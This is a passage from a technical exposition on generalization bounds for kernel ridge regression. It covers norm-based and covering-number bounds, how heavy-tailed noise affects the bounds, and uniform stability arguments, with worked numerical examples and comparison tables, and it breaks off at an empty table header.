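The slack between 15σ² and 0.284σ² is a factor of 54. This example has an exact solution, so we can trace where the factor comes from. For a fixed function f, the average loss on fresh labels at the training inputs, minus the training loss, is (2/n) Σ ε_i f(x_i) plus a term that does not involve f. The argument for random signs also applies to noise, so the largest value of this sum over the ball is on average at most 2σB√(tr K)/n. At the fitted norm, this bound is 0.67σ².

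| Source of slack | Factor |
|---|---|
| Radius from the zero function (10σ) instead of the fitted norm (2.6σ) | 3.8 |
| Steepest slope of the loss (6σ) instead of its typical slope (2σ) | 3 |
| Counting the noise in the imagined second sample | 2 |
| Worst function in the ball instead of the fitted one | 2.4 |

The worst function in the ball is the one that aligns most with the noise, whatever its training loss. Along the first eigenvector, its component is about 20 times that of the noise, while the fit retains 99% of the noise component. Its training loss is about 4.9σ², nearly five times that of the zero function, so it would never be the minimiser. Localised complexities reduce this part of the slack by including only functions near the target.

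When there is something to learn, the bound also becomes looser relative to the average gap as n grows. Suppose the target lies along the tenth eigenvector with mean square σ², as before. The fit keeps half of the target, so the fitted norm settles at about 5σ. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples at the same λ lowers the first term of the bound from 8.7σ² to 0.77σ², and the average gap from 0.284σ² to 0.003σ². Some of the difference between the two is unavoidable in a guarantee for a single sample, because even a function fixed in advance has a training loss that varies by about 0.014σ² at 10,000 examples.

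### Covering numbers

An older way to handle an infinite class is to replace it with a finite one. A cover of the ball is a finite set of functions such that every function in the ball is within η of some member of the set at every input. The earlier bound for m functions applies to the functions in the cover. Replacing a function in the ball with the nearest one in the cover changes the training loss and the expected loss by at most Lη each.

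The covering number is the size of the smallest cover. *The Covering Number in Learning Theory* (Zhou, 2002) shows that for a Gaussian kernel in d dimensions, the logarithm of the covering number grows no faster than (ln(B/η))^(d+1). For inputs in [0, 1], bandwidth h = 1 and η = B/10, Zhou's bound on this logarithm is about 3,000. Doubling the radius with η held fixed raises this bound to about 3,400 but doubles the first term of the Rademacher bound.

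The bound depends on the radius only through its logarithm, which helps when norms are large, but its constants are large. With a log covering number of 3,000, it takes about 150,000 examples to bring the margin down to a tenth of the range of the loss. The margin also grows with d, so the bound is much weaker for inputs with many dimensions.

### Fitted norms on real data

With a fixed radius, the bound falls as 1/√n. If the radius is set to the fitted norm, the bound rises whenever that norm grows faster than √n. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) fitted kernel models to Fashion-MNIST, a data set of clothing pictures, with the penalty taken to zero. Their kernel compared two inputs through the derivatives of a neural network's output with respect to its parameters. For a randomly initialised ResNet-18, ‖f̂‖/√n increased with n while the test loss fell.

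Wei and colleagues varied the sample size and the penalty for five combinations of network and data, and compared ‖f̂‖/√n with the test loss. The correlation was negative in all five, between −0.48 and −0.79, so a larger ‖f̂‖/√n tended to go with a lower test loss. When they tuned the penalty separately at each sample size, the Fashion-MNIST test loss fell roughly as n^(−0.17) and ‖f̂‖/√n rose roughly as n^0.12.

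None of this contradicts the uniform bound, which is only an upper limit, but a user who ranks models or sample sizes by the bound can get the order backwards. Over-penalising may explain some of the negative correlation, because a heavy penalty shrinks the norm and hurts the predictions, but it can't explain the rise of ‖f̂‖/√n at zero penalty.

Wei and colleagues argue that the targets have very large norms. When labels are almost free of noise, the unpenalised fit is the projection of the target onto the span of the kernel functions centred on the training points, so its norm can't exceed the target's. A fitted norm that keeps growing therefore implies a very large, perhaps infinite, target norm. This also undermines bounds that use the target's norm, such as Wu's.

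Noisy labels can also make norms grow. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) prove this in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* for classifiers built from a Gaussian kernel on a bounded region in d dimensions. If the labels are noisy and the classifier gets every training label right, with a margin above some fixed t on a fixed share of them, then with high probability its norm is at least A·exp(Bn^(1/d)), where A and B are constants (B is not the radius here).

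Noise keeps the expected loss above some positive level, so a function with zero training loss has a large gap between its training and expected loss. The proof uses the uniform bound to show that a ball can contain such a function only if the ball's complexity is of order n. For a Gaussian kernel, complexity grows only as a power of the logarithm of the radius, so the radius must be enormous.

Belkin and colleagues also measured norms on artificial data with 50 input dimensions and two well-separated classes. Flipping labels to add 1% noise raised the norm more than tenfold, but the classifiers still had about 1% test error, the lowest possible. The theorem guarantees little growth in the norm here, because n^(1/50) rises only from 1.15 to 1.20 between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The evidence for growth in this setting comes from the measurements. Without a penalty, the training loss is zero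 and the bound would have to account for all of the test loss. A penalty limits the norm, but a small one limits it only weakly.

### Tighter norm bounds

Several recent papers try to improve the norm-based approach. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) derives a bound from the training path. For kernel ridge regression, this bound recovers the Rademacher bound and is tighter when the average squared label is at most 1. The comparison relies on the largest diagonal entry of K being at most the trace. The corollary assumes that K has full rank and that the kernel has finitely many features.

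In the classical bound for logistic loss, the confidence term multiplies log(1/δ) by the average of k(x,x), which is the sum of the kernel operator's eigenvalues. *Dimension-free uniform concentration bound for logistic regression* (Nakakita, 2024) replaces that sum with the largest eigenvalue. This weakens the condition for training and expected loss to converge uniformly over the ball by removing a factor of log n.

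Nakakita's bound improves the condition but not the numerical values. For Gaussian inputs, one term in the bound is at least 200/√n. Until n is above 80,000, that term alone exceeds 0.69, the logistic loss of always predicting a probability of one half.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, replace the inequality with an exact relation. For linear and random-feature models, they show that the norm of the fitted weights concentrates around a value given by a formula, and they relate the expected test error to that value. For pure noise, σ²(tr S − tr S²)/(nλ) is a simple example of such a formula. An exact relation avoids the slack of a worst-case bound, but it holds only for the models and data distributions that the theory covers, a restriction that a uniform bound does not have.

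### Uses of the uniform bound

The bound proves that kernel ridge regression is consistent, meaning that its expected loss approaches the lowest one available in the function space. Suppose labels never exceed Y in size. The radius is then Y/√λ, the largest possible error grows at the same rate as λ shrinks, and both terms of the bound are of order b²Y²/(λ√n). They vanish if λ goes to zero while λ√n goes to infinity, as with λ = n^(−1/4). For any function f in the space,

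R(f̂) ≤ R_n(f̂) + λ‖f̂‖² + gap ≤ R_n(f) + λ‖f‖² + gap ≤ R(f) + λ‖f‖² + 2·gap,

where "gap" is the bound for a ball that contains both functions. The last two terms vanish as n grows, so in the limit f̂ is as good as any f. Nothing here assumes that the target has a finite norm, or that it is smooth. For a Gaussian kernel on a bounded region, functions in the space can come arbitrarily close to any target in average squared error, so the limit is the lowest expected loss that any predictor can have.

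When the target has a finite norm, the uniform argument gives an excess risk of order ‖g‖²/√n. Wu notes that this rate is tight without further assumptions, and that the argument also covers other Lipschitz losses and other powers of the norm in the penalty. The sharper methods that use the exact solution work only for squared loss with a squared norm. Page and Grünewälder also work with balls, and under their weakest assumptions the noise need only have bounded variance. The bounded-difference step fails for unbounded noise because it needs a finite M.

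The bound can also compare kernels if it uses the fitted norm. Multiplying a kernel by a constant c multiplies tr K by c and divides ‖f̂‖² by c for the same function, so the product ‖f̂‖√(tr K) doesn't depend on the kernel's scale. The trace alone is a poor measure of a kernel's flexibility, because every Gaussian kernel has a trace of n, whatever its bandwidth. The next table keeps the trace of the 100-point example, with λ = 0.01 and pure noise, and varies how it is divided among the eigenvalues.

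| Eigenvalues of K/n | df(λ) | First term, radius 10σ | First term, typical fitted norm | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, equal to 1.635 (constant kernel) | 0.99 | 15σ² | 0.12σ² | 0.020σ² |
| 1/j² | 14.2 | 15σ² | 4.0σ² | 0.284σ² |
| All 100 equal (very narrow bandwidth) | 62 | 15σ² | 7.4σ² | 1.24σ² |

When the radius is known in advance, the bound is the same for all three kernels. When the fitted norm is used instead, the bound puts the kernels in the right order and is 6 to 14 times the average gap. It is exactly 6 times the gap when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, because the worst function in the ball is then proportional to the fit. The ordering is reliable here because the labels are pure noise, so a large norm can only come from fitting noise. In the image experiments, much of the norm came from the target, and the ordering failed.

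## How noise tails affect the bounds

The uniform bound over a ball works only if the loss has an upper limit M. Squared error under Gaussian noise has no such limit, so the last section capped the loss at 9σ². Without a cap, how much of the bound holds depends on how fast the probability of large noise falls off, and it varies across parts of the training loss.

### Sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential variables

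A random variable Z with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with scale τ if

E exp(sZ) ≤ exp(s²τ²/2) for every real number s.

A random variable Z is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ if E[exp(sZ)] ≤ exp(s²τ²/2) for every real s. A mean-zero Gaussian with standard deviation τ satisfies this with equality. A fair coin flip between +1 and −1 satisfies it with τ = 1, because (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)/2 is at most exp(s²/2). The condition implies that |Z| exceeds t with probability at most 2·exp(−t²/(2τ²)) for any t > 0.

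Z is sub-exponential with parameters ν and a if

E exp(sZ) ≤ exp(s²ν²/2) whenever |s| < 1/a.

An exponentially distributed waiting time minus its mean has no sub-Gaussian scale. If the mean wait is 1, the moment generating function of this difference is e⁻ˢ/(1 − s) for s < 1 and infinite for s ≥ 1, whereas a sub-Gaussian variable's is finite for every s. The wait exceeds six times its mean with probability 0.25%, while a Gaussian variable is more than six standard deviations above its mean with probability of about one in a billion.

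Every bounded variable with mean zero is sub-Gaussian, every sub-Gaussian variable is sub-exponential, and every sub-exponential variable has finite variance. Teutsch and colleagues note that Gaussian distributions describe thermal noise in resistors, some sub-exponential distributions describe errors in wind power forecasts, and log-normal distributions, which have finite variance but are not sub-exponential, describe company sizes.

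An equivalent definition uses moments, and it makes squaring easy to follow. Let ‖Z‖_p be the pth root of E|Z|^p. Z is sub-Gaussian if ‖Z‖_p grows no faster than √p, and sub-exponential if it grows no faster than p. Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, write ‖Z‖_ψ2 for the largest value of ‖Z‖_p/√p and ‖Z‖_ψ1 for the largest value of ‖Z‖_p/p. If Z is sub-Gaussian, then

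‖Z²‖_p = (‖Z‖_2p)² ≤ 2p·(‖Z‖_ψ2)²,

so Z² is sub-exponential. The error y − f(x) is the noise plus g(x) − f(x), which is bounded when f and g both have finite norm. Sub-Gaussian noise therefore makes the squared loss sub-exponential.

### An inequality for losses without a limit

With Gaussian noise, changing a single label can change the training loss by any amount, so McDiarmid's inequality gives only the trivial bound of 1 on the probability of a large deviation.

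Maurer and Pontil replace the largest possible change with a measure of the tails. Take a function F of n independent examples, such as the largest deviation over a ball. Fix every example except the kth, let that one vary, and subtract the mean. Let c_k be the largest ψ1 norm that the result can have, whatever the other examples are, and let c be the largest of the c_k. Then F exceeds its mean by more than t with probability at most

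exp(−t²/(4e²Σc_k² + 2e·c·t)).

For small t, the sum in the denominator dominates and the tail looks Gaussian. For large t, the other term dominates and the probability falls only exponentially in t. Their proof bounds an entropy of F one example at a time and adds the bounds.

Maurer and Pontil also prove a version that uses ordinary moments in place of ψ1 norms in the sum, which helps when typical fluctuations are small and only the far tail is heavy. For the average of 100 squared Gaussian noise terms, the basic inequality bounds the excess over σ² by 0.99σ² at 95% confidence, and the version with fourth moments bounds it by 0.86σ². The exact 95% bound, from the chi-squared distribution, is 0.24σ².

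Combined with symmetrisation, the inequality gives a uniform bound for losses whose slope never exceeds 1, such as the absolute error or the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For a ball of radius B and n ≥ ln(1/δ), the largest deviation is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(8/√n)·(Bb + ‖y‖_ψ1)·(1 + 2e√ln(1/δ)).

Neither the labels nor the loss needs an upper limit. The rate is still 1/√n, but the constants are large. In the 100-point example, with the typical fitted norm of 2.6σ as the radius, the bound is 34σ, while always predicting zero has an expected absolute error of 0.8σ. The bound falls to 0.1σ at about 12 million examples.

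### Clipping and truncation

The result doesn't cover squared loss, whose slope is unbounded. Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, points out that the standard theory of least squares assumes bounded functions and labels because the contraction step needs a bounded slope and Talagrand's inequality, a sharper relative of McDiarmid's, needs a bounded loss.

The norm limits the size of a function's values, since |f(x)| ≤ b‖f‖. For labels known to lie between −Y and Y, clipping the predictions to the same interval gives a tighter limit and never increases the loss. Gaussian noise is unbounded, but one can truncate the labels at a level they rarely reach. With 95% probability, all 100 noise terms are below 4.1σ in size, and all of 10,000 are below 5.1σ. The range of the loss then grows only like ln n, so truncation loosens the bound by a logarithmic factor.

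Truncation shifts the mean label more when the noise has heavier tails, because large labels contribute more to the mean. If E y² is at most v, replacing every label larger than a threshold T with zero shifts the mean label by at most v/T. Teutsch and colleagues use a threshold of √v·n^(1/4) for n examples when nothing else is known about the labels. With 100 examples, the threshold is 3.2√v and the shift is at most 0.32√v. With 10,000 examples, the threshold is 10√v and the shift is at most 0.1√v.

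### The three parts of the training loss

Truncation treats the loss as a single quantity, but the noise enters it in two different ways. Writing y_i = g(x_i) + ε_i and expanding the square gives

R_n(f) = (1/n)Σ ε_i² + (2/n)Σ ε_i(g − f)(x_i) + (1/n)Σ (g − f)(x_i)².

The training loss of f is the sum of the noise average, the cross term and the squared approximation error. If f is fixed in advance, the expected values of these terms are σ², zero and the excess risk of f, respectively. The gap between training loss and expected loss is the sum of the three terms' deviations from these values.

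Squared noise appears only in the noise average, which doesn't depend on f and so needs no uniform bound. The cross term is linear in f and in the noise. The last section's bound on it, 2σB√(tr K)/n, now for functions with ‖f − g‖ ≤ B, requires only that the noise have finite variance.

The squared approximation error contains no noise, but controlling its deviation requires bounded functions, and the kernel ensures that they are bounded. Let h = f − g have coefficients h_j in an orthonormal basis of the function space, and let u_j(x) be the coefficients of the bump at x. Then h(x)² = Σ_j Σ_l h_j h_l u_j(x)u_l(x), which is linear in the products h_j h_l. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected largest deviation is at most B²b²/√n. Maurer and Pontil use the same rewriting for principal subspace analysis, which finds the low-dimensional subspace closest to the data.

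In the 100-point example at the typical fitted norm, the cross term contributes 0.67σ² and the squared approximation error contributes 1.1σ². Their sum, 1.8σ², is less than half of the 4.0σ² obtained with the capped loss, but still about six times the average gap of 0.284σ².

Van de Geer (2013), in *On the uniform convergence of empirical norms and inner products*, gives high-probability versions for general function classes. Her bound on the squared approximation error multiplies the complexity of the class by the largest root-mean-square size of its functions, so it is tighter when the class contains only functions close to the target. She assumes sub-Gaussian noise for the cross term.

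### The noise average sets a floor

For Gaussian noise, ε² has variance 2σ⁴, so its average over n examples has standard deviation σ²√(2/n), whatever model is fitted. That is 0.14σ² at 100 examples and 0.014σ² at 10,000. For other noise, the 2 in both formulas becomes κ − 1, where κ = E ε⁴/σ⁴.

| Noise distribution | κ | Standard deviation of the noise average, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between +σ and −σ | 1 | 0 |
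| Gaussian | 3 | 0.14σ² |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential) | 6 | 0.22σ² |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 0.28σ² |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | infinite | infinite |

Coin-flip noise is a special case because its square is constant. The two-point example used this noise, so its training losses varied only through the other two parts of the loss.

For nearly all other noise, the gap in a single sample can't shrink faster than 1/√n, even when the excess risk does. Van de Geer's result for least squares on p features shows both rates. It assumes sub-Gaussian labels but allows the linear model to be wrong. The squared distance between the fit and the best linear function is of order p·ln p/n, while the difference between the training loss and the expected loss of the best linear function is bounded only by the square root of that order. If n grows a hundredfold with p fixed,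 the bound on the excess risk relative to the best linear function falls by a factor of 100, and the bound on the error in the training loss falls by a factor of 10.

The noise average cancels when one compares two models on the same sample. For two functions fixed in advance,

R_n(f₁) − R_n(f₂) = (1/n)Σ [(g − f₁)² − (g − f₂)²](x_i) + (2/n)Σ ε_i(f₂ − f₁)(x_i).

If f₁ and f₂ differ by d in root mean square over the inputs, noise gives the difference between their training losses a standard deviation of 2σd/√n. Suppose f₂ is the target and f₁ is off by 0.1σ, so that their expected losses differ by 0.01σ². With 10,000 examples, each training loss has a standard deviation of at least 0.014σ², which is larger than this gap, but the difference between the training losses has a standard deviation of only 0.002σ². With 100 examples, that rises to 0.02σ², twice the gap, so the comparison is of little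 use. For fitted models, each training loss also needs its own correction of 2σ²·df(λ)/n before the comparison is fair.

### Learning without concentration

The same cancellation lets a proof bound the excess risk without showing that the training loss is close to the expected loss. Mendelson considers least squares over a closed convex class, such as a ball. Let f* be the best function in the class and ξ_i = f*(x_i) − y_i. The training loss of f minus that of f* is

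(1/n)Σ (f − f*)²(x_i) + (2/n)Σ ξ_i(f − f*)(x_i).

This is at most zero for the fitted function, because f* was also a candidate. So if the average of (f − f*)² outweighs the cross term for every f farther than some distance r from f*, the fitted function must lie within r of f*.

The proof needs only a lower bound on the average of (f − f*)², which is much easier to get than a two-sided bound. In Mendelson's example, |Z| is 2√n with probability 1/n² and 1 otherwise. With n = 100, E Z² is 1.04. In about 1% of samples, a large value raises the average of Z² to at least 4, which breaks any upper bound close to the mean. But the average is never below 1, so a lower bound of half the mean always holds.

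Mendelson's condition is that, for some u and q above zero, every difference h between two functions in the class satisfies |h(x)| ≥ u‖h‖₂ with probability at least q, where ‖h‖₂ is the root mean square of h. Then |h| is at least u‖h‖₂ on about a fraction q or more of the sample, so the sample average of h² is at least about qu²‖h‖₂². A bound on the ratio of the fourth moment of h to its squared second moment implies the condition.

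The resulting error bound is the larger of two quantities, one that depends only on the class and one that measures how well the class can match the actual noise. Mendelson compares it with the standard bound for linear functions whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most R. The standard bound on the squared error is of order R²/√n whatever the noise level σ. The new bound is the larger of R²/n and Rσ/√n, up to logarithms, so it shrinks with the noise until it reaches R²/n.

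The condition fails for some kernel classes, however. The function space of a Gaussian kernel contains functions close to a bump of any width, and the condition ignores scale, so a ball of any radius contains small copies of them. For inputs spread continuously over an interval, a narrow enough bump is near zero with probability as close to 1 as one likes, and no q works. For kernel ridge regression, the bounded kernel can do the job instead. It controls the squared approximation error from both sides, which leaves only the noise to handle. If the target lies in the function space, the penalised fit satisfies

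(1/n)Σ (f̂ − g)²(x_i) + λ‖f̂‖² ≤ λ‖g‖² + (2/n)Σ ε_i(f̂ − g)(x_i),

with no squared noise on either side.

This argument shows that the fitted function is good, but it does not make the training loss a better estimate of the expected loss, because the noise average can still make the two differ substantially.

### Noise with only a few finite moments

Most theory for kernel ridge regression assumes that the noise is sub-exponential. For example, *Uniform convergence for Gaussian kernel ridge regression* (Dommel and Lakshmanan, 2025) requires E|ε|^p ≤ C^p·p! for every whole number p. Student's t and Pareto noise break this condition, because their high moments are infinite.

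Mollenhauer, Mücke and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal*, assume only that E|ε|^q is bounded by a constant Q for some q ≥ 3. For a target in the function space, they obtain the same optimal rates as under sub-exponential noise, with the same choice of λ, which doesn't depend on q.

The fit depends on the noise only through the average of the functions ε_i·k(·, x_i), so it never involves squared noise. The Fuk–Nagaev inequality bounds the norm of such an average. If Q and σ² bound the qth and second moments of the norms of the summands, the average exceeds t with probability at most

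c₁·(Q/(t^q n^(q−1)) + exp(−c₂t²n/σ²)),

where c₁ and c₂ depend only on q. The exponential term is the usual Gaussian behaviour of an average. The polynomial term accounts for a single huge draw: one summand exceeds nt with probability at most Q/(nt)^q, and there are n of them. Mollenhauer and colleagues show with t-distributed variables that neither term can be improved in general.

At a fixed failure probability δ, the polynomial term gives a margin of order (Q/(δn^(q−1)))^(1/q), which shrinks faster than 1/√n as n grows. So with enough data, the Gaussian term dominates. Mollenhauer and colleagues give a formula for the sample size at which this happens. The table evaluates it for σ = 1 and Q = 10, with c₁ set to 1.

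| Finite moments q | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,800 | 152,000 |
| 4 | 24 | 132 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 |

If the noise has three finite moments, a guarantee with failure probability δ = 0.001 needs about 40 times as much data to reach the Gaussian regime as one with δ = 0.01. With too little data to reach that regime, the margin scales as δ^(−1/3), so cutting δ tenfold roughly doubles it. In the Gaussian regime, the same cut increases the margin by about 17%.

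Heavy-tailed noise affects the training loss more than the fit. For example, t-distributed noise with 3.5 degrees of freedom has a finite third moment but an infinite fourth moment, so the optimal rates hold but ε² has infinite variance. The fluctuations in the sample average of ε² then shrink like n^(−0.43), more slowly than 1/√n. The average correction 2σ²·df(λ)/n remains exact at fixed inputs, because its derivation uses only the noise variance, but a single training loss can be much farther from its average than under Gaussian noise.

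Two papers extend the approach. Wang (2026), in *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions*, approximates the kernel with a limited number of random features, which makes large data sets practical. The rates stay optimal, even for some targets outside the function space, but the minimum sample size is somewhat larger. *Statistical guarantees for signature kernel ridge regression* (2026) studies kernels that compare whole paths, such as time series. For Brownian paths, k(x,x) itself has heavy tails, so b is infinite, and the paper uses the Fuk–Nagaev inequality for a kernel with finitely many moments.

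### Error bands under non-Gaussian noise

Tails matter most for guarantees that hold at every input at once. At an input x, the noise contributes Σ w_i(x)ε_i to the prediction, where the weights w_i(x) are the entries of (K + nλI)⁻¹ times the vector of kernel values k(x, x_i). Let |w| be the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Teutsch and colleagues bound this contribution at a single input, with probability 1 − δ, by:

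| Noise | Bound on the noise contribution |
|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, scale τ | √(2 ln(2/δ))·τ·\|w\| |
| Sub-exponential, parameters ν and a | the larger of √(2 ln(2/δ))·ν·\|w\| and 2 ln(2/δ)·a·max \|w_i\| |
| Variance at most σ² | σ·\|w\|/√δ |

The sub-exponential bound has the same form as the sub-Gaussian one when no single training point has a large weight. The bound for finite-variance noise comes from Chebyshev's inequality. At δ = 0.001 its multiplier is 32, compared with 3.9 for sub-Gaussian noise.

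Teutsch and colleagues cover all inputs by laying a grid over them, dividing δ among the grid points and adding a small term for the inputs in between. With 1,000 grid points, the sub-Gaussian multiplier rises from 3.9 to 5.4 and the Chebyshev multiplier from 32 to 1,000. Truncating the labels restores logarithmic growth but requires a bound on the second moment of the labels, and hence on the size of the target.

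One test of the bands used a simulated controller that had to keep a system within a safety limit while learning part of its dynamics under chi-squared noise, which is sub-exponential. With the sub-exponential band and 1,000 data points, the controller found a provably safe action in 71.6% of test states. With the truncation band, it found none once it had more than 50 data points, and with the Chebyshev band it never found any.

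## Stability: changing one training example

Stability analysis measures how much the fitted function changes when one training example changes. If no single example matters much, the fit can't have adapted closely to any of them, so its training loss should be near its expected loss. This analysis depends on the fitting method, whereas a uniform bound covers every function in a ball, including many that no fit would choose.

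A fitting method has uniform stability γ if replacing any one example, in any sample of size n, changes the loss at every point (x, y) by at most γ. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced the idea with a definition that removes one example instead of replacing it. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so the paper's constants double under the definition used here.

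The definition is strict because it covers the worst sample and the worst test point. If the loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for an error, γ is either 0 or 1, and 0 means that the data have no influence. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use losses that change gradually with the prediction.

### How the penalty limits the change

Suppose the loss ℓ is convex in the prediction and Lipschitz with constant L. Let J be the penalised objective on the original sample and J′ the objective after z_i′ replaces the example z_i. Let f̂ and f̂′ be their minimisers.

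The penalty makes J curve upwards in every direction, so moving away from the minimiser has a definite cost:

J(f) ≥ J(f̂) + λ‖f − f̂‖² for every f.

The proof considers the point a fraction t of the way from f̂ to f. The training loss is convex, so its value there is at most the weighted average of its values at f̂ and f. The squared norm there equals the corresponding weighted average minus t(1 − t)‖f − f̂‖². Since f̂ minimises J, J(f̂) is at most the value of J at this point, which gives t·J(f̂) ≤ t·J(f) − λt(1 − t)‖f − f̂‖². Dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives the result.

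Now apply the inequality to J at f̂′ and to J′ at f̂, and add the two:

2λ‖f̂′ − f̂‖² ≤ [J(f̂′) − J(f̂)] + [J′(f̂) − J′(f̂′)].

The objectives J and J′ differ only in the loss on one example, so nearly everything on the right cancels. What remains is 1/n times

[ℓ(f̂′, z_i) − ℓ(f̂, z_i)] + [ℓ(f̂, z_i′) − ℓ(f̂′, z_i′)].

The two functions differ by at most b‖f̂′ − f̂‖ at any input, so each bracket is at most Lb‖f̂′ − f̂‖. Dividing through by 2λ‖f̂′ − f̂‖ gives

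‖f̂′ − f̂‖ ≤ Lb/(λn).

Predictions therefore move by at most Lb²/(λn), and losses by at most L times that, so

γ = L²b²/(λn).

In the two-point example, flipping the noise at input 0 changes the label there from 2 to 0 and moves f̂(0) from 1.375 to 0.125. The norm of the change in f̂ is 1.32. The bound on this norm is 7.5, which is the steepest slope of the squared loss involved in the swap, 3.75, divided by nλ = ½.

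Squared loss has no single L, and the usual fix is to assume that labels lie between −Y and Y. Predictions can then be as large as bY/(2√λ), so the slope can reach 2Y + bY/√λ. For small λ this makes γ of order b⁴Y²/(λ²n), which does not shrink as n grows if λ = n^(−1/2). Bousquet and Elisseeff's ridge regression example takes labels between 0 and Y and uses L = 2Y, which is correct only if predictions stay in the same range as the labels. Their bound on the norm doesn't guarantee this. For a loss with a fixed slope, such as absolute error, the formula holds whatever the labels are.

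### The average gap is at most γ

Suppose we draw a sample and one extra example z′ independently from the same distribution. Swapping z′ with a training example z_i changes no probabilities, so the training loss on z_i equals, on average, the loss at z′ of a model trained with z′ in place of z_i. The expected loss equals, on average, the loss at z′ of the model trained on the original sample. The two models' samples differ in one example, so their losses at z′ differ by at most γ. The average gap between expected and training loss therefore lies between −γ and γ.

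For kernel ridge regression, the stability bound can be compared with the exact gap at fixed inputs, 2σ²·df(λ)/n. The degrees of freedom df(λ) never exceed b²/λ, so the exact gap is at most 2σ²b²/(λn). The stability bound with the typical slope L = 2σ is twice this maximum. It is therefore loosest when df(λ) is far below b²/λ, as it is when the eigenvalues fall quickly. In the 100-point example, b²/λ is 164 and df(λ) is 14.2.

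That example also has nλ = 1, so γ = L²b², which is too large to be useful. At an error of 3σ the slope is 6σ, which gives γ = 59σ², although the loss at that error is only 9σ². Even the typical slope gives γ = 6.5σ², while the actual average gap is 0.284σ². More data reduce γ only if nλ grows. With 10,000 examples and the same λ, nλ is 100 and the two values of γ fall to 0.59σ² and 0.065σ².

### From the average to a single sample

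We can infer little about the gap on the sample at hand from an average gap below γ. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) point out in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* that the gap can be negative, so Markov's inequality doesn't apply. For example, a gap of +1 on half of all samples and −1 on the other half averages to zero.

Bousquet and Elisseeff handled this with McDiarmid's inequality. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M. Replacing one example changes the expected loss by at most γ. It changes the training loss by at most γ + M/n, since the replaced example can change its own term by M. The gap therefore moves by at most 2γ + M/n, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

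R(f̂) ≤ R_n(f̂) + γ + (2γn + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The term with M is the margin of error for a function fixed in advance. The term with γ is of order γ√(n log(1/δ)), which is √n times the bound on the average. When λ = n^(−1/2), γ is of order 1/√n, so the bound does not fall to zero as n grows.

*Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) explains where the √n comes from. Up to an error of 2γ, the gap is an average of n terms g_i. Each g_i compares the loss on a fresh example with the loss on z_i, for a model trained with a random substitute for z_i. Changing any one of the other n − 1 examples can move g_i by 2γ, so g_i can fluctuate by about γ√n. The 2002 argument allows for all n terms fluctuating together, but they are nearly uncorrelated, because g_i averages to zero over z_i and g_j averages to zero over z_j. The covariance of any two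 terms is therefore at most 4γ², and the average of all n terms has variance of order γ² + M²/n, with no √n.

Chebyshev's inequality turns a variance bound into a guarantee, but the margin grows like 1/√δ, as it did for the error bands. The margin therefore becomes large when someone fits many models, keeps the best and has to divide δ among them.

### Removing the √n

*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) proved the variance bound and replaced the stability term with √(γM log(1/δ)). Its method came from differential privacy, the study of algorithms whose output reveals little about any one person's data. The method bounds the average of the largest gap among many independent samples.

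Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 paper started from a simpler observation, that one can bound the gap on n examples by the gap on a smaller set of m. With M = 1, the 2002 bound for m examples is of order γ√m + 1/√m. This is smallest at m = 1/γ, where it equals 2√γ, so the 2018 bound follows almost at once. To improve on it, they subtracted the mean from the losses, clamped the extreme values and repeated the reduction about log n times, which gave a stability term of γ log n·log(n/δ).

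Bousquet and colleagues shortened the proof by grouping the examples into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n, and averaging out one level of blocks at a time. Each level contributes a term of order γ log(1/δ), and there are log₂ n levels, so the stability term is of order γ log n·log(1/δ). They asked whether the remaining log n factor was necessary.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen reduced the term to γ log(1/δ) in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (August 2026). In November, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gave a different and more general proof in *Algorithmic Stability I*.

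The table takes L = b = M = 1, so that γ = 1/(λn), and holds δ fixed. Each entry is the order of the stability term. Every high-probability bound also has a sampling term of order 1/√n.

| Bound | Stability term | λ = n^(−1/2) | λ = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap only | γ | 1/√n | 1 |
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | 1 | √n |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(γ log(1/δ)) | n^(−1/4) | 1 |
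| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ log n·log(n/δ) | (log n)²/√n | (log n)² |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ log n·log(1/δ) | log n/√n | log n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ log(1/δ) | 1/√n | 1 |

At λ = 1/n, each of these bounds is at least of the order of the largest possible loss, so none is useful. At λ = n^(−1/2), the bound improved from constant order to order 1/√n, the same order as for a function fixed in advance.

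A bound of smaller order can still be larger at ordinary sample sizes. Ignoring constants, the 2019 term is larger than the 2018 term at λ = n^(−1/2) until n reaches a few hundred billion. The August 2026 result has explicit constants and bounds the pth-moment norm of the gap by 33pγ + M√(2p/n). Applying Markov's inequality with p = ln(1/δ) multiplies this bound by e, so the stability term is about 270γ at 95% confidence. The 2002 term is about 2.4γ√n, which is smaller up to about 12,000 examples.

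Take a kernel model with b = 1 fitted by absolute error, with labels between 0 and 1, predictions clipped to that range and λ = 0.1. The whole margin between training and expected loss is then:

| n | γ (bound on average gap) | 2002 margin | August 2026 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
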